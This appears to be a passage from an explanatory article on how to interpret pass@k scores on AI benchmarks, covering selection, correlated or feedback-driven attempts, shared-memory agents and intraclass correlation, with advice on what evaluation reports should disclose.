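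A developer may instead generate several answers but fix in advance which one will be graded. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded the first of the four. Choosing by position has the same effect as choosing at random, so the score of 42 out of 42 is a single-attempt result. The one small exception is that Anthropic resampled one of the 24 solutions at a lower effort setting because the original attempt ran out of space.

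Selection can also be part of the product. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a ChatGPT setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, that uses parallel computation to produce one response. For a user of that setting, one request is one attempt, so the score of the whole system is its pass@1. Readers need to convert the score only if they want to estimate how the underlying model would do with a single sample.

If a developer doesn't say whether it used a selector, an independent test can help show whether it did. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested, although it noted that developers could inflate such scores by voting. This comparison would catch a large boost from selection but could easily miss one as small as the 0.7 points o1 gained from voting over 64 answers.

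## Attempts that share conditions or learn from earlier failures

MLE-Bench Revised tests how well an AI agent can build machine-learning models, using 72 problems in the style of Kaggle data-science competitions. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the agent could make up to three submissions per problem and see its score on the hidden test set after each one. It could use the first score to improve the second submission, so the attempts were not independent. OpenAI scores the result by its percentile rank among reference solutions, so there is no pass rate to convert. If a developer instead reported the share of problems solved within three submissions, the figure would look like an ordinary pass@3, but the formula for independent attempts would not apply.

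The original *MLE-bench* recommends at least three separate runs with different random seeds and reports their average. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of the original competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. If the eight attempts were separate runs, the 34.1% implies a pass@1 between 5.1% and 34.1%, a range that includes the measured 16.9%.

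The table shows how the range of possible pass@1 values for a pass@12 of 46% depends on how the attempts are related. Pass@1 here means the success rate of a first attempt or, in the last row, of one agent working alone.

| Relationship between attempts | Lowest pass@1 | Highest pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.0% | 46% |
| Share a hidden condition | 5.0% | 46% |
| Deliberately different, with equal success rates | 3.8% | 46% |
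| Identical | 46% | 46% |
| Later attempts use feedback from earlier ones | 0% | 46% |
| Agents exchange notes while they work | 0% | 100% |

### Attempts that share a hidden condition

All 12 attempts at a challenge may run on the same faulty server or use the same variant of a prompt. In *Operon-S1* (2026), a paper on biomedical agents, an overloaded computer slowed the tests so much that 36% to 62% of the graded items in each batch reached the time limit. The researchers stopped those batches and reran them with fewer tasks at once. Other changes in conditions are harder to notice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents through hosted models without controlling the version, load or routing, and ran the systems in one of its comparisons on consecutive days.

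Attempts are exchangeable if their joint probabilities don't depend on their order. Attempts on the same faulty server can be exchangeable even though they are correlated. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence of successes and failures that could continue indefinitely behaves as if chance first picked a success rate p, and every attempt then succeeded independently at that rate. In the server example, the state of the server determines p.

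The chance that all k attempts at a task fail is therefore the average of (1 - p)^k over the possible conditions. The benchmark score also averages over tasks, so each combination of task and condition acts like a separate task. The proof of the lower limit works for any spread of success rates, whatever causes it, so the limit stays at 5.0%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the equivalent result that, for a given average success rate, attempts that share a hidden state have a pass@k no higher than that of independent attempts.

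Suppose a model has a 19.0% success rate on every challenge when the server works, but for half the challenges, chosen at random, a fault makes all 12 attempts fail. Pass@12 is 46% and pass@1 is 9.5%, the same as if half the challenges were impossible. If the server instead had a separate 50% chance of failing on each attempt, pass@1 would still be 9.5%, but pass@12 would be 69.8%.

The standard estimator of pass@k also stays unbiased, because every set of k exchangeable attempts has the same chance of containing a success. But it estimates pass@k for attempts that share a condition, and a user whose attempts run on different days or servers may get a higher pass@k.

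A condition that affects the whole benchmark at once is a bigger problem because adding tasks doesn't average it out. Suppose one prompt gives a success rate of 5.0% on every task and another gives 0.5%. A developer who happens to use the better prompt gets a pass@12 of 46%. The lower limit is correct for that prompt, but the average success rate over both prompts is about 2.8%.

### Deliberately different attempts

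A developer may also make the attempts different on purpose. Suppose each challenge has 26 possible approaches, only one of them works, and the model tries 12 different ones in random order. Pass@12 is 12/26, or 46%, while each attempt succeeds with probability 1/26, or 3.8%. The 3.8% is below the 5.0% limit because the model never repeats an approach that has failed. If it chose an approach at random each time, pass@12 would be 37.5%.

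The random order makes these attempts exchangeable, but de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply because the model runs out of approaches after 26 attempts. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains that the theorem can fail for finite sequences but holds approximately for a few attempts from a much longer exchangeable sequence. With 2,600 approaches of which 100 work, trying 12 different ones gives a pass@12 of 37.6%, almost the same as choosing at random each time with repeats allowed.

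Only the simpler lower limit, P_k/k, still holds. If the 12 attempts have equal success rates, pass@1 is at least 3.8%, and it equals this limit in the example with 26 approaches.

The way a developer assigns prompts to attempts can greatly affect pass@12. Suppose a developer has 12 prompts, and only one of them works on any given challenge, with a success rate of 46%. A random prompt then succeeds 3.8% of the time, but pass@12 depends on which prompts the developer uses across the 12 attempts.

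| Prompts for the 12 attempts | pass@12 |
|---|---|
| Each prompt once | 46% |
| A new random prompt for every attempt | 37.4% |
| One random prompt per challenge, repeated 12 times | 8.3% |

If the developer uses each prompt once in a fixed order, the limit of 3.8% applies only to the average over the 12 prompts, so the first prompt could fail on every challenge.

### Attempts that use feedback

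When later attempts can use error messages or scores from earlier ones, pass@1 can be zero whatever the reported score. Suppose that on 46% of the challenges, the first attempt always fails but reveals a password that every later attempt uses to succeed. If the model can't solve the other challenges, pass@12 is 46% and pass@1 is zero. The lower limit of 3.8% doesn't hold here because the attempts have different success rates. The upper limit of 46% still holds because a success on the first attempt also counts towards pass@12.

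The number of successes isn't enough to determine pass@1 either. If the first attempt at a challenge fails and the next 11 succeed, the usual estimate, c/n, is 91.7%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore restrict their model to fresh attempts with a fixed success rate on each problem. They exclude self-reflection, code repair guided by test results, and jailbreak prompts that adapt to earlier responses.

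Information can also pass between attempts by accident. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud service cleared only the working directory when it reused a container, so a later job could inherit installed packages and temporary files. The researchers found no sign that any agent read another run's results, but they had not logged container IDs, so they couldn't tell which jobs had shared a container.

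*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes an extreme form of memory. If a benchmark's environment never changes, an agent can store one successful sequence of actions and replay it blindly. If the agent gets k attempts to find such a sequence, its success rate on replay equals the original pass@k.

#### Agents that share notes

Some systems run several agents on the same task and let them exchange information before any of them finishes. *Learning to Share* (2026) gives the agents a common memory and trains the system to decide what to store there. With the memory, the parallel system was more accurate and finished 8.4 minutes sooner on average than without it. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), an agent can question another agent about its findings, and a small model decides whether each question is worth asking. This improved results over independent parallel agents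 on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, and WebShop, which tests online shopping. The system uses the agents' own confidence ratings to choose one agent's result to submit, so its score is also a best-of-n score.

A team's score sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the score of an agent working alone. An agent might do worse alone because it lacks the others' discoveries. *Ask on Demand* warns that too much sharing can draw all the agents towards the same misleading lead, so an agent might also do better alone.

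In its expert-supervised hacking tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents against a browser and an operating system. A reader can still count the combined work of Astra and its subagents as one attempt, as with gpt-5-thinking-pro. But the successful exploits are the team's results and don't provide a success rate for a single agent.

### Identical attempts

If a model's decoding is deterministic, or a cache returns a saved answer, all the attempts at a task may be identical. Pass@k then equals pass@1, so a reader who knows that the attempts were identical can convert a pass@12 of 46% to a pass@1 of exactly 46%.

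A very consistent model gives almost the same results without any copying. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data science, GPT-6 Astra made ten attempts at each task in a small set. On the tasks with yes-or-no grading, its chance of at least one success and its chance of succeeding every time both barely changed with the number of attempts. Identical attempts would produce the same pattern. A reader would need to compare the answers themselves to tell which explanation is right, since independent attempts at a long task rarely produce the same text.

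### Measured correlation between attempts

Researchers often measure the similarity of repeated attempts by the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = (variance of p across tasks) / [pass@1 × (1 - pass@1)]

The ICC is 0 on the even benchmark and 1 on the split benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The ICC was between 0.59 and 0.95 for the 14 models with consistent settings. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. GPT-4.1 had a pass@1 of 59.6%, and their figures imply that a second attempt would add only 5.5 points. It would have added 24 points if all the problems had been equally hard.

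*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, found similar ICCs for agents. It ran two agents three times on each of 80 tasks, and the ICC was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini.

Differences in difficulty are enough to produce these correlations, so they don't show that attempts shared a server or affected one another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests checking for hidden correlation by comparing the chance that all k attempts succeed with the k-th power of the average success rate. Across a whole benchmark, differences in difficulty can also create a gap between these two values. On the split benchmark, all four attempts succeed 50% of the time, while 0.5^4 is 6.25%, even though the attempts are independent.

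A better test is to repeat one task in several batches, on different days or servers. In the faulty-server example, two attempts in the same batch would both succeed 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for two attempts from different batches. Difficulty can't explain that gap because the task is the same. Zhou and colleagues looked for differences between their five numbered runs, but note that this check can't detect gradual changes in the service or a link that affects all five runs equally.

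A reader can still use the ICC to estimate pass@1. For a beta distribution, the ICC equals 1/(α + β + 1), so the ICC and one pass@k score together determine pass@1. With the ICCs for DeepSeek and Gemini, a pass@12 of 46% corresponds to a pass@1 of about 25% to 27%. With the wider range of ICCs that Zhou and colleagues found, pass@1 is about 22% to 42%. These estimates are far above the 5.0% limit, but they depend on hacking challenges varying in difficulty about as much as the tasks in those two studies.

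### What a report needs to disclose

*ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes its three attempts per task in enough detail to rule out most of these problems. Each attempt resets the environment and the agent's history, and the agent receives no solution or grading feedback from earlier attempts. The researchers allow a retry only when an infrastructure fault invalidates an attempt, and they record every retry. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures.

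The rule on retries matters because a reported pass@12 can include extra attempts. If a developer reran every failed attempt once and counted the better result, the score would be a pass@24, and the lower limit for a score of 46% would fall from 5.0% to 2.5%.

To tell the different cases apart, a reader needs to know:

- what an agent can see from earlier attempts or from other agents, including scores, error messages, files and stored memories
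- whether every attempt uses the same model version, prompt, temperature and tools, and how the developer assigned any differences
- which attempts shared a server, container or hosted service, and when they ran
- whether deterministic decoding or a cache could repeat an answer, and how many distinct answers the model gave
- which failures led to a retry, and whether the developer stopped after the first success
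- the result of each attempt in order

The ordered results are especially useful when attempts use feedback, because the success rate of the first attempts then directly estimates pass@1. This estimate is noisy because it uses only one attempt per task, but the developer can reduce the noise by restarting the whole sequence several times.
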